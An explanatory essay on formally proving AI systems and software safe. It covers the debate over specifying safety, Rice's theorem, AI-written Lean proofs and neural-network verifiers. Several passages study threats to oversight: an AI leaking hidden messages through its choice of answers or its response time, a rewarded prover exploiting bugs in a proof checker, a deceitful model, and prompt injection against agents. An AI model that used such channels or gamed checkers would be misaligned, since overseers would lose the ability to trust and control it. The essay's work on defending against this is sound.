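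Dickson's objections are strongest for biology and human behaviour. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, and they chose a minimal cell to make the task manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state, and Google scientists' map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

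Ammann replies that it would be enough to compare every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to show that no pair lets the virus in. Nobody would have to predict the whole illness, and each comparison needs a model of only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Because the method is cautious, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The method is sound only if it covers every route to harm. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model of the proteins alone would miss them. Dickson also mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert DNA directly into human cells without a virus.

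Omohundro's solution avoids modelling the biology. In his comment on Ammann's essay, he wrote that a body such as a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would establish that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. He said that he and Tegmark had not proposed a system that works out which sequences are safe, but their 2023 text went further and called for design software that produces only designs provably safe for humans. The narrower claim about the machine is far easier to specify, and its world model has to cover only the machine and its attackers. The safety of the sequences then depends on the board's judgement, and any sequence it wrongly approves will pass the check.

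Safety seems impossible to specify for conversation. Dickson gives the example of proving that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation. The reader might post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to anyone, so the modeller cannot even decide whose minds to include in the world model. Ammann agrees that specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable, but thinks the proof-based approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains.

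Yet Ammann also wants to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate anyone who deals with them directly. To prevent hidden messages, she would require a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. A thousand questions would still allow up to a thousand bits, and many useful tasks have more than one correct answer. Ammann suggests relaxing the rule where necessary and instead limiting how much information the AI's choice among correct answers can carry. A commenter noted that the time the AI takes to answer could carry information too.

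Proving what a program does is much easier than proving that it harms nothing elsewhere, even if we consider only its effects on other computers. A commenter in the exchange with Omohundro accepted that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, or even a proof of its complete behaviour. But the program might still trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server on the internet through ordinary requests. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach, including flaws that nobody knows about.

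Omohundro replied to such doubts that his aim is narrower. He wants infrastructure that withstands attacks by AI, with software free of security holes, cryptography free of mathematical weaknesses and hardware that does not leak signals. A database's owner would prove the database secure, without anyone having to prove that every program on the internet is harmless. The engineers of the HACMS helicopter did much the same when they used seL4 to protect its critical code from whatever ran in the Linux partition.

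Protected infrastructure does not restrain an AI that operates outside it. One commenter imagined a hostile AI that builds its own hidden factories, and Omohundro agreed that the problem could be huge. His long-term design requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, which would take worldwide political agreement as well as engineering.

Both sides expect AI to help find proofs. Dickson doubts that it will help as much with world models, because human experts have already put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping, and an AI at expert level would add more of the same kind of work. He concludes that enough help would come only with superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to speed up modelling as well, but somebody still has to measure how the virus or the power grid behaves.

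### Matching the proof to the machine

Anyone with a copy of a mathematical proof can check it, but Dickson points out that a proof about a DNA synthesiser is useful only if the physical machine matches the one the proof describes. To confirm the match, the owner would have to compare the circuits with the design and look for manufacturing defects and hidden backdoors. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the hardware at all. Dickson expects guarantees of this match to require intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which would itself create security risks.

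Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which can show that a certificate belongs to a specified system and that nobody has altered it. This does not show that the chip matches its design, and she accepts that the hardware itself must be trustworthy. That is hard to ensure. In one attack that Tegmark and Omohundro mention, a capacitor hidden in a chip charges slightly each time a certain rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a backdoor. They want protected factories, and sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys, but they list provable versions of these sensors as an unsolved research problem. Any guarantee about a physical device therefore still requires inspection, which a regulator might manage for DNA synthesisers but hardly for every drone.

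### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics cite Rice's theorem, from 1953, as a logical obstacle to verifying AI. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of its behavior, as opposed to its code, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The reason lies in the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose somebody had a perfect safety checker, which could determine whether any program ever outputs the command "launch". For any program P, one could build this new program:

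```
run P and discard its output
output "launch"
```

The new program outputs "launch" if and only if P stops, so running the perfect checker on it would show whether P stops. This would work for every P, which contradicts Turing's result. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a similar construction to argue that no program can decide, for every AI model, whether it is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI able to run arbitrary programs is undecidable. That conclusion does not follow for a particular AGI, because undecidability means that no single method correctly answers every question in an infinite family. People can still answer individual questions, as they did with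 the two-case proof about the throttle program and the proof of seL4.

A gatekeeper can reject every program that comes without a valid proof, so it doesn't need a perfect checker. It will reject some safe programs, including, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some whose safety can't be proved from the chosen axioms. But if the checker and axioms are sound, it will never admit a program that violates the specification within the model. Omohundro responded similarly to the halting problem, arguing that engineers can design their systems for verification, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary software. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about alignment in general but accepts that restricted systems may be verifiable. It concludes only that these results limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use.

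In practice, the limit is effort. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could run a program until it either stops or repeats an earlier state, but there are far too many states for this to work. Engineers have to restrict a system enough to prove things about it while keeping it useful. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, a question Rice's theorem does not settle. If that doubt is correct, this strategy would not work for some AI systems.

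### Specifications that permit the wrong result

Even with an accurate world model and a system they can verify, engineers have to write down what they want. For a simple task like sorting a list, the obvious specification is that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two elements out of order.

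The table shows how one might repair the specification, using the input [3, 1, 3], whose correct output is [1, 3, 3]. Each row keeps the requirements above it. The last column counts how many of these four wrong outputs the specification rejects: [], [1, 3], [1, 1, 3] and the unsorted [3, 1, 3].

| Requirement added | A wrong output that still passes | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [] | 1 of 4 |
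| A value is in the output if and only if it is in the input | [1, 3] | 2 of 4 |
| The output is as long as the input | [1, 1, 3] | 3 of 4 |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | None | 4 of 4 |

The final version still sets no limit on running time. If the entries are patients sorted by age, it also doesn't specify the order of two patients who are the same age. A human programmer asked to "sort this list" would never write a program that returns nothing, but an automated search for a program with a proof has no common sense to rule that program out, and it is the easiest one to verify.

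Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote, in the verification language Dafny, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because it does not require the shared elements to appear in the result.

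### Checking that a specification means what its author meant

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent formalization" for translating informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. He thinks the main difficulty is that only the user knows what they meant. For example, a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could call for [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4].

An automated method exposed the fault in GPT-4's specification. It starts from inputs with known correct outputs and corrupts the outputs. A good specification should accept the correct outputs and reject the corrupted ones, and its score is the share of corrupted outputs it rejects, as in the last column of the sorting table. According to Lahiri, the method also found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. But the score depends on which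 corruptions are used. Without [1, 1, 3] among the wrong outputs, the third sorting specification would have scored 100%. Lahiri notes that the corruptions should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, instead generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. For example, a user who wants the elements that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] share can reject [2, 2] to show that the result should contain no repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, correct evaluations of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

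These results come from small, self-contained functions, where a user can quickly see whether an output is right. Lahiri lists software with side effects and complex dependencies as an open problem, and asks what a specification would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. Safety specifications are harder still, because nobody can quickly see whether a year of power-grid decisions will harm anyone. Ammann suggests specifying only which states a system must avoid, instead of everything people value, and using AI to find surprising consequences of a draft specification. She also counts it as an advantage that outsiders can read an explicit specification and object to it.

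AI agents, which act through other software on a user's behalf, often have to interpret ambiguous instructions. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes formal specifications for these agents but allows some conditions to be written in natural language. Another system must then interpret those conditions, and the proof does not show that it interprets them correctly. Fixed rules avoid this problem but have trouble with context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. They argue that fixed rules either admit attacks that manipulate context or block legitimate requests.

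### Which objections hold against which claims

| Claim | What the guarantee depends on | Objections that hold |
|---|---|---|
| A program meets a short specification, for example about logins | The hardware and a list of possible attacks | The specification or the list may be incomplete |
| A device does only what a list permits | A model of the device and its attackers | Someone must inspect the device, and the list may be wrong |
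| A physical system stays within set limits | Bounds on how it behaves | The bounds may be false, or too loose to be useful |
| An AI system's actions harm nobody, anywhere | Models of bodies, minds and other systems | Nobody has adequate models, measurements or a specification |
| One procedure decides for every AI system whether it is safe | None is possible | Rice's theorem excludes it |

To support their claim that only proof can make AGI controllable, Tegmark and Omohundro need more than the first two rows. They would have to show either that people can prove an AI harmless in the world at large or that securing computers and dangerous equipment makes such a proof unnecessary, and they have shown neither. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future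 AI when arguing that they are necessary. He conceded that different advocates often make the two arguments.

The complaint does not apply to someone who claims only that proof can secure particular software and devices. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed that work but said better software security is not really an AI safety agenda, although it can be part of one. Another commenter thought this too dismissive, because a safety plan that relies on a well-aligned AI can fail if someone steals a copy of the AI and uses it against the plan.

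## AI-written software with machine-checked proofs

Proof works best for particular pieces of software with short specifications, but until recently few projects could commit the years of expert work that a proof like seL4's required. AI systems can now write programs together with proofs about them, and a user can benefit from this without trusting the AI. A person approves a specification, the AI supplies a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects them.

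### From proof-carrying code to scalable formal oversight

This arrangement predates the AI systems that now make it attractive. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) considers how a computer could safely run a program from a stranger, such as an add-on that works inside the operating system. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the program reads and writes only its own memory. The stranger sends a program and a proof. The owner's computer derives from the program a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy, and then checks that the proof establishes this formula.

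The formula is derived from the program that arrived, so an attacker gains nothing by attaching a valid proof about a different program. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program, which can run at full speed without safety checks during execution. The sender has to find the proof, which is the hard part. In the 1990s, this difficulty mostly limited the method to simple properties such as memory safety, for which software could generate proofs automatically.

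Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for proposals in which an untrusted AI supplies its work with a proof that a machine can check. Max von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026) turns these proposals into a research agenda, parts of which he is pursuing with Quinn Dougherty. He argues that AI systems produce work faster than people can audit it and that it may be impossible to make the systems themselves trustworthy, whereas a formal check is equally reliable whatever the model's abilities or intentions. Von Hippel has a commercial interest in the idea, as he co-founded a start-up that works on autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal reasoning into a language that a proof checker can read.

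### One program from specification to acceptance

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company, and the company wants a program that keeps spending within a limit. The AI writes this in Lean:

```
def spend (limit total : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => total
  | r :: rest =>
      if total + r ≤ limit
      then spend limit (total + r) rest
      else spend limit total rest
```

The program goes through a list of requests, each for a whole number of pounds. It approves a request `r` if adding it keeps the total of approved requests within the limit, and refuses it otherwise. With a limit of 100 and requests for 60, 50 and 30, it approves 60, refuses 50 because the total would be 110, and approves 30, for a final total of 90.

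The person in charge has approved this specification:

```
theorem within_limit (limit : Nat) (requests : List Nat) :
    spend limit 0 requests ≤ limit
```

It covers every limit and every list of requests, however long. The obvious approach is induction. One proves the claim for the empty list, then shows that if it holds for some list, it also holds with one more request at the front. The empty list is easy, but the second step fails. After approving 60, the program continues from a total of 60, while the assumption covers only runs that start from 0. The AI has to find a more general statement that does survive the step. Here it is enough to allow any starting total within the limit:

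```
theorem stays_within (limit : Nat) (requests : List Nat) :
    ∀ total, total ≤ limit →
      spend limit total requests ≤ limit := by
  induction requests with
  | nil =>
      intro total h
      simpa [spend] using h
  | cons r rest ih =>
      intro total h
      simp only [spend]
      split
      · next ok => exact ih (total + r) ok
      · exact ih total h
```

The `nil` case covers the empty list, which leaves the total unchanged. In the `cons` case, `ih` is the assumption about the remaining requests. If the program approves `r`, the new total has passed its test, here called `ok`, and is within the limit, so `ih` applies. If the program refuses `r`, the old total is still within the limit, so `ih` applies again. The original theorem follows by setting the starting total to 0. The general statement plays the same role as the invariants in the seL4 proof.

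Suppose the AI had first written the test as `total ≤ limit`, leaving out the new request. The program would then accept a single request for 500 when the limit is 100. The theorem would be false of this program, so a sound checker would reject every attempted proof until the AI corrected the code, even if no person noticed the bug.

Before the program runs, the company's system must also confirm that the theorem is still the one the person approved. It must reject any proof that adds its own axioms or uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step. After that, nobody has to read the proof. But the theorem only limits the number the program returns. A program that approved everything and returned 0 would satisfy it, and so would one that refused everything. Two copies of the correct program, each keeping its own total, could together spend twice the limit.

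### How fast the cost is falling

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed in 2024 that AI could find difficult formal proofs. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A second system solved a geometry problem, which brought the combined score to silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. It had learned by attempting millions of formal statements and was rewarded when Lean accepted a proof, so nobody had to grade its work.

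General-purpose systems soon became useful too. An expert at the verification company Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but he still had to act as its "project manager" for the proof as a whole.

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and it was 129 pages long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. People contributed the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional remarks about priorities.

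The agents kept a shared graph of the theorems still to prove, after earlier attempts had failed because agents lost track of the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. These reviews saved effort, but the final result didn't depend on them, because a sound checker accepts no proof of a false intermediate statement. The final theorem matches the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's community library, so the agents could not have changed its meaning by inventing convenient definitions.

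Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a human effort to formalise the same theorem. In *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, he compared the 11 days with his grant of £1 million over five years, for which he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. He wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. Six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at a hypothetical price of $50 per million. Agents that keep rereading a large project also use many input tokens, so the full cost could be much higher.

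By November, Anthropic researchers could do the same job in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. That month the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof covers tens of thousands of pages. Axiom reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 of the published papers.

| Work | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, 2009 | About 20 person-years |
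| Olympiad problems, AlphaProof, 2024 | Up to three days of computation per problem |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's project | £1 million over five years, for part of the proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude, August 2026 | 11 days and about six billion output tokens |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude, November 2026 | 30 hours |
| Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, Claude, 2026 | Three days on three consumer subscriptions |

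These figures don't form a single cost trend, because elapsed time can fall when more agents work in parallel, and the tasks differ in difficulty. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem also had a published argument to follow, which agents verifying a new program would not have. Even so, labour costs like those of seL4 no longer show what a proof has to cost.

### The 722 manuscripts

When an AI both finds an argument and formalises it, people have to judge work that no human understood beforehand. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each advance. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, readers can learn what the release establishes from twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Willison (2026) put the token cost at less than $2,000 a problem, but noted that OpenAI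 had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent such sums on without success.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each family cost about eleven times that estimate, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%.

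About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, although Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. A reviewer who trusts the checker can concentrate on whether the formal statements of these results express the intended theorems, while somebody has to follow the whole argument for the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

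OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery to OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A complete Lean proof of the argument would have exposed the error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but worries about serious mistakes in the more than half that lack Lean proofs.

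Errors can also spread from one result to another in a collection like this. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed either result.

The manuscripts with Lean proofs still needed human attention because, as Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is harder to check for some results than for others. The formal statement of the most prominent result, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so it leaves little room for a hidden change of meaning.

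A related fault appeared in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may therefore be correct even though no machine has checked the proof in the paper. The same problem arises in software if a proof covers one version of a program and a company runs another. Necula avoided this by deriving the formula from the program that was about to run.

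### Verified programs

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, measured how often language models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The term "vericoding" is meant to contrast with "vibe coding", in which people accept AI-written code without checking it closely. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, and a task counts as solved only if the language's verifier accepts the result.

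| Language | Specifications | Success rate of off-the-shelf models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to automatic solvers, while Lean usually needs more explicit proofs. That probably explains part of the gap, but the three sets of tasks also differ. Adding a plain-English description did not help the models much. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the model only has to get an existing program through the verifier, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, well before the Fermat proof, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

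Most of the vericoding tasks are self-contained, whereas a proof in a real project may depend on definitions and earlier theorems in many files. VeriSoftBench (2026), from Jocelyn Qiaochu Chen and collaborators, tests how well models handle such dependencies, using 500 proof tasks from open-source Lean projects. Provers specialised in mathematics did poorly, and models were less likely to succeed when a proof depended on more of the surrounding project. Success rates rose when the models received only the material a proof needed, but many tasks remained unsolved.

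Von Hippel has also collected 54,000 property-based tests, which check a general property of a program on many random inputs. His collaborators are turning them into Lean theorems, so that an AI model has to prove the property for all inputs. The theorems are about simplified versions of the programs, so the original code may still contain a bug even if the proof succeeds.

AI has also produced verified versions of everyday software. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, at every compression level, for files below one gigabyte. Kiran Gopinathan later used automated testing to search for crashes and found no memory errors in the verified code. He did find two faults in code the proof didn't cover: a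 memory error in Lean's runtime, which supports every compiled Lean program, and a separate fault in an unverified archive reader.

### What an accepted proof leaves out

An accepted proof is evidence about one program, not about the AI's aims or what the AI will do next. A deceitful model can write a correct sorting routine, and a thousand correct routines would not show that its advice is honest. Von Hippel considers this independence from the model an advantage, because the method would work even if nobody ever learned to make models trustworthy. Because each proof covers only one program, every new program needs its own specification and check. A program can also meet its specification and still do harm, so von Hippel regards better tools for writing specifications as the missing piece of the agenda. He thinks they are probably necessary before the rest can work in practice, and says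 that nobody has come close to providing them.

Much useful work is not code and has no obvious theorem to prove. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel says that scalable formal oversight would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. It also would not prevent companies from using correct software for profitable but socially risky purposes. A person who acts on an AI's report can also carry out the AI's plan without any program failing a check.

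Formal methods can still restrict some of an agent's actions when its work as a whole has no specification. Von Hippel suggests monitors that enforce precise rules about which files or services the agent may use. But permissions that look harmless individually may combine to give the agent an ability nobody meant to grant, and he lists detecting such combinations as an open problem. All these checks add to the cost of using AI, so companies may decline to adopt them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so each user of such a model would also have to be persuaded to adopt the checks.

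### When the checker is wrong

A false theorem can also pass because of an error in the checker. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, pass in the summer of 2026. Von Hippel's list of such errors also includes inconsistent axioms, library definitions that do not mean what users assume, incomplete validation of proof files, and ordinary security holes in the surrounding software.

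Rare bugs in a proof checker are more dangerous when an untrusted AI writes the proofs. A mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to coincide with a flaw in the checker's kernel. An AI rewarded for every accepted proof may make millions of attempts, and training will reinforce whatever passes, including a proof that passes only because of a bug. A checker's good record with human users is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand an AI. Testing has the same problem with attackers who choose their inputs.

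The main remedy is to keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect and to trust everything else as little as possible. Proofs can also be run through a second, independently written checker, so that a false proof would be accepted only if both checkers missed the error. Anthropic used two external tools on the Fermat proof: nanoda, an independent checker, and comparator, which confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself. On a machine with 96 processor cores, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib does, so outsiders can repeat the check, but it takes a lot of computing.

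Two checkers give less protection than one might calculate by multiplying their error rates, because both may implement the same mistaken rule. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs tended to fail together. Trying to break a checker can find some of the remaining flaws. Von Hippel and Dougherty have begun to feed Lean large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it ever accepts a contradiction. A checker that did could be made to accept any statement, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

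### Does this work make AI more capable?

A commenter on von Hippel's essay asked whether the agenda might do more harm than good by making possibly misaligned agents better at programming. A proof checker can grade millions of attempts with little compute, which makes formal problems excellent training material, as AlphaProof showed. Von Hippel himself recommends them for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The skills a model gains this way may carry over to writing other software, including software that nobody checks.

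Von Hippel replied that he shares the concern. He expects AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years whatever his field does, and is unsure whether it will be any good at formal methods by then. He would therefore rather advance formal methods so that people have some chance of controlling such systems, but he added that he might be "disastrously wrong".

His uncertainty about formal methods looks dated after the Fermat proof and the October manuscripts, and this changes his argument. If the leading companies are already training strong provers, safety researchers who build more add little to either AI's abilities or safety. ARIA reached a similar conclusion when it moved money from machine learning to tools. Work on specifications, independent checkers and secure sandboxes is easier to defend against the objection, because it adds less to an AI's general programming ability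 and produces things the companies' provers do not supply.

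## Proofs about trained neural networks

AI can now write proofs about ordinary software, but the most powerful AI systems are neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from numbers called weights rather than from rules a programmer wrote down. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, so a proof about a particular network has to start from its finished weights.

Each neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple function to the result. In verification research this function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into many regions and computes a linear formula within each one.

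### Stating the property

Researchers usually state a property in the form "for every input in this region, the output stays in that set". For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given photo of a stop sign by at most 1/255 in each colour value, which is one step on the usual scale. The allowed outputs are those in which "stop sign" scores higher than any other label. Researchers call this property local robustness because it covers only pictures close to one photo.

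The region can also have a direct physical meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property to prove could be that the network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft for any distance and speed within a given range.

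A verifier looks for a proof of the property or for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output is not allowed. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier finds neither in time, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

### From intervals to branch and bound

The simplest method pushes the whole region through the network as ranges of numbers. Suppose two neurons receive the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one result from the other:

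```
y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)
```

The true value of y is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each term, which is 0 to 1, so the lowest possible difference is 0 − 1 and the highest is 1 − 0. The resulting bound on y, [−1, 1], is correct but far too wide, because the calculation leaves out the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

Splitting the input range tightens the bound. If x lies between 0 and ½, both terms do too, so y lies in [−½, ½]. The other half of the range gives the same result, so halving the range halves the width of the bound. Splitting it into a hundred equal pieces would shrink the bound to [−0.01, 0.01]. This takes little computation for one input, but a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3072 pieces.

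Linear relaxation keeps formulas in x instead of bare ranges. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so y = x − x = 0, without any splitting. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, ReLU has a bend at zero and no single linear formula describes it. The verifier can still enclose it between two straight lines, for any slope α from 0 to 1:

```
α·x  ≤  ReLU(x)  ≤  (x + 1)/2
```

Using the upper line for the first term of y and the lower line for the second gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α·x. When α = ½, the x cancels and the bound is ½, whereas α = 0 gives a bound of 1. Because the bound depends on the slope α, leading verifiers optimise it automatically. Other verifiers use zonotopes. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, a zonotope contains every point reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. If two neurons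 share a direction, their common movement along it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as x does when α = ½.

The remaining error comes from the bend in ReLU at x = 0. The verifier can remove this error by treating x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases. ReLU(x) is x in the first case and 0 in the second, and y is 0 in both.

| Method | Bounds on y for x in [0, 1] | Bounds on y for x in [−1, 1] |
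|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Intervals, with the input range halved | [−½, ½] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear relaxation with slope ½ | 0 | [−½, ½] |
| Linear relaxation, split at the bend | 0 | 0 |

Branch and bound applies this idea to a whole network. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, it picks a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative and treats the two signs as separate branches. It repeats this until it has proved every branch or found a counterexample. It doesn't need to split neurons whose sum keeps the same sign throughout the region, which is why small regions are easier. But n uncertain neurons produce up to 2^n branches.

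### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Verifying a ReLU network means asking whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on the network's input and output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this question is NP-complete. A method that answered it quickly for every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

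One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, one has to make each variable true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list holds, such as "a or not b or c". Two small formulas are enough:

```
clause:    1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)
variable:  ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)
```

The clause formula gives 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The variable formula is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network can add up the clause formulas in one output and the variable formulas in another. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause formula 1 and the variable formulas add up to 0. A fast verifier would solve the puzzle by finding such an input or ruling it out.

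This is a weaker obstacle than Rice's theorem. A ReLU network has finitely many branches, so branch and bound always finishes in principle, and the result concerns the worst case, which networks in practical use may not resemble. The result also implies that a true property may have no short proof, whereas a single counterexample is enough to disprove a false one.

### The 2026 verification competition

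Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which 13 tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions with time limits, such as 100 seconds for each question about a vision transformer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, answered 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that does no branching, answered 46%.

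| Network | Parameters | Property | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 each | Advice obeys rules over ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 (139 proved) |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 (all proved) |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 160 of 200 (127 proved) |
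| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives changes of various sizes | 36 of 45 (none proved) |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in each colour value | 123 of 200 (all proved) |
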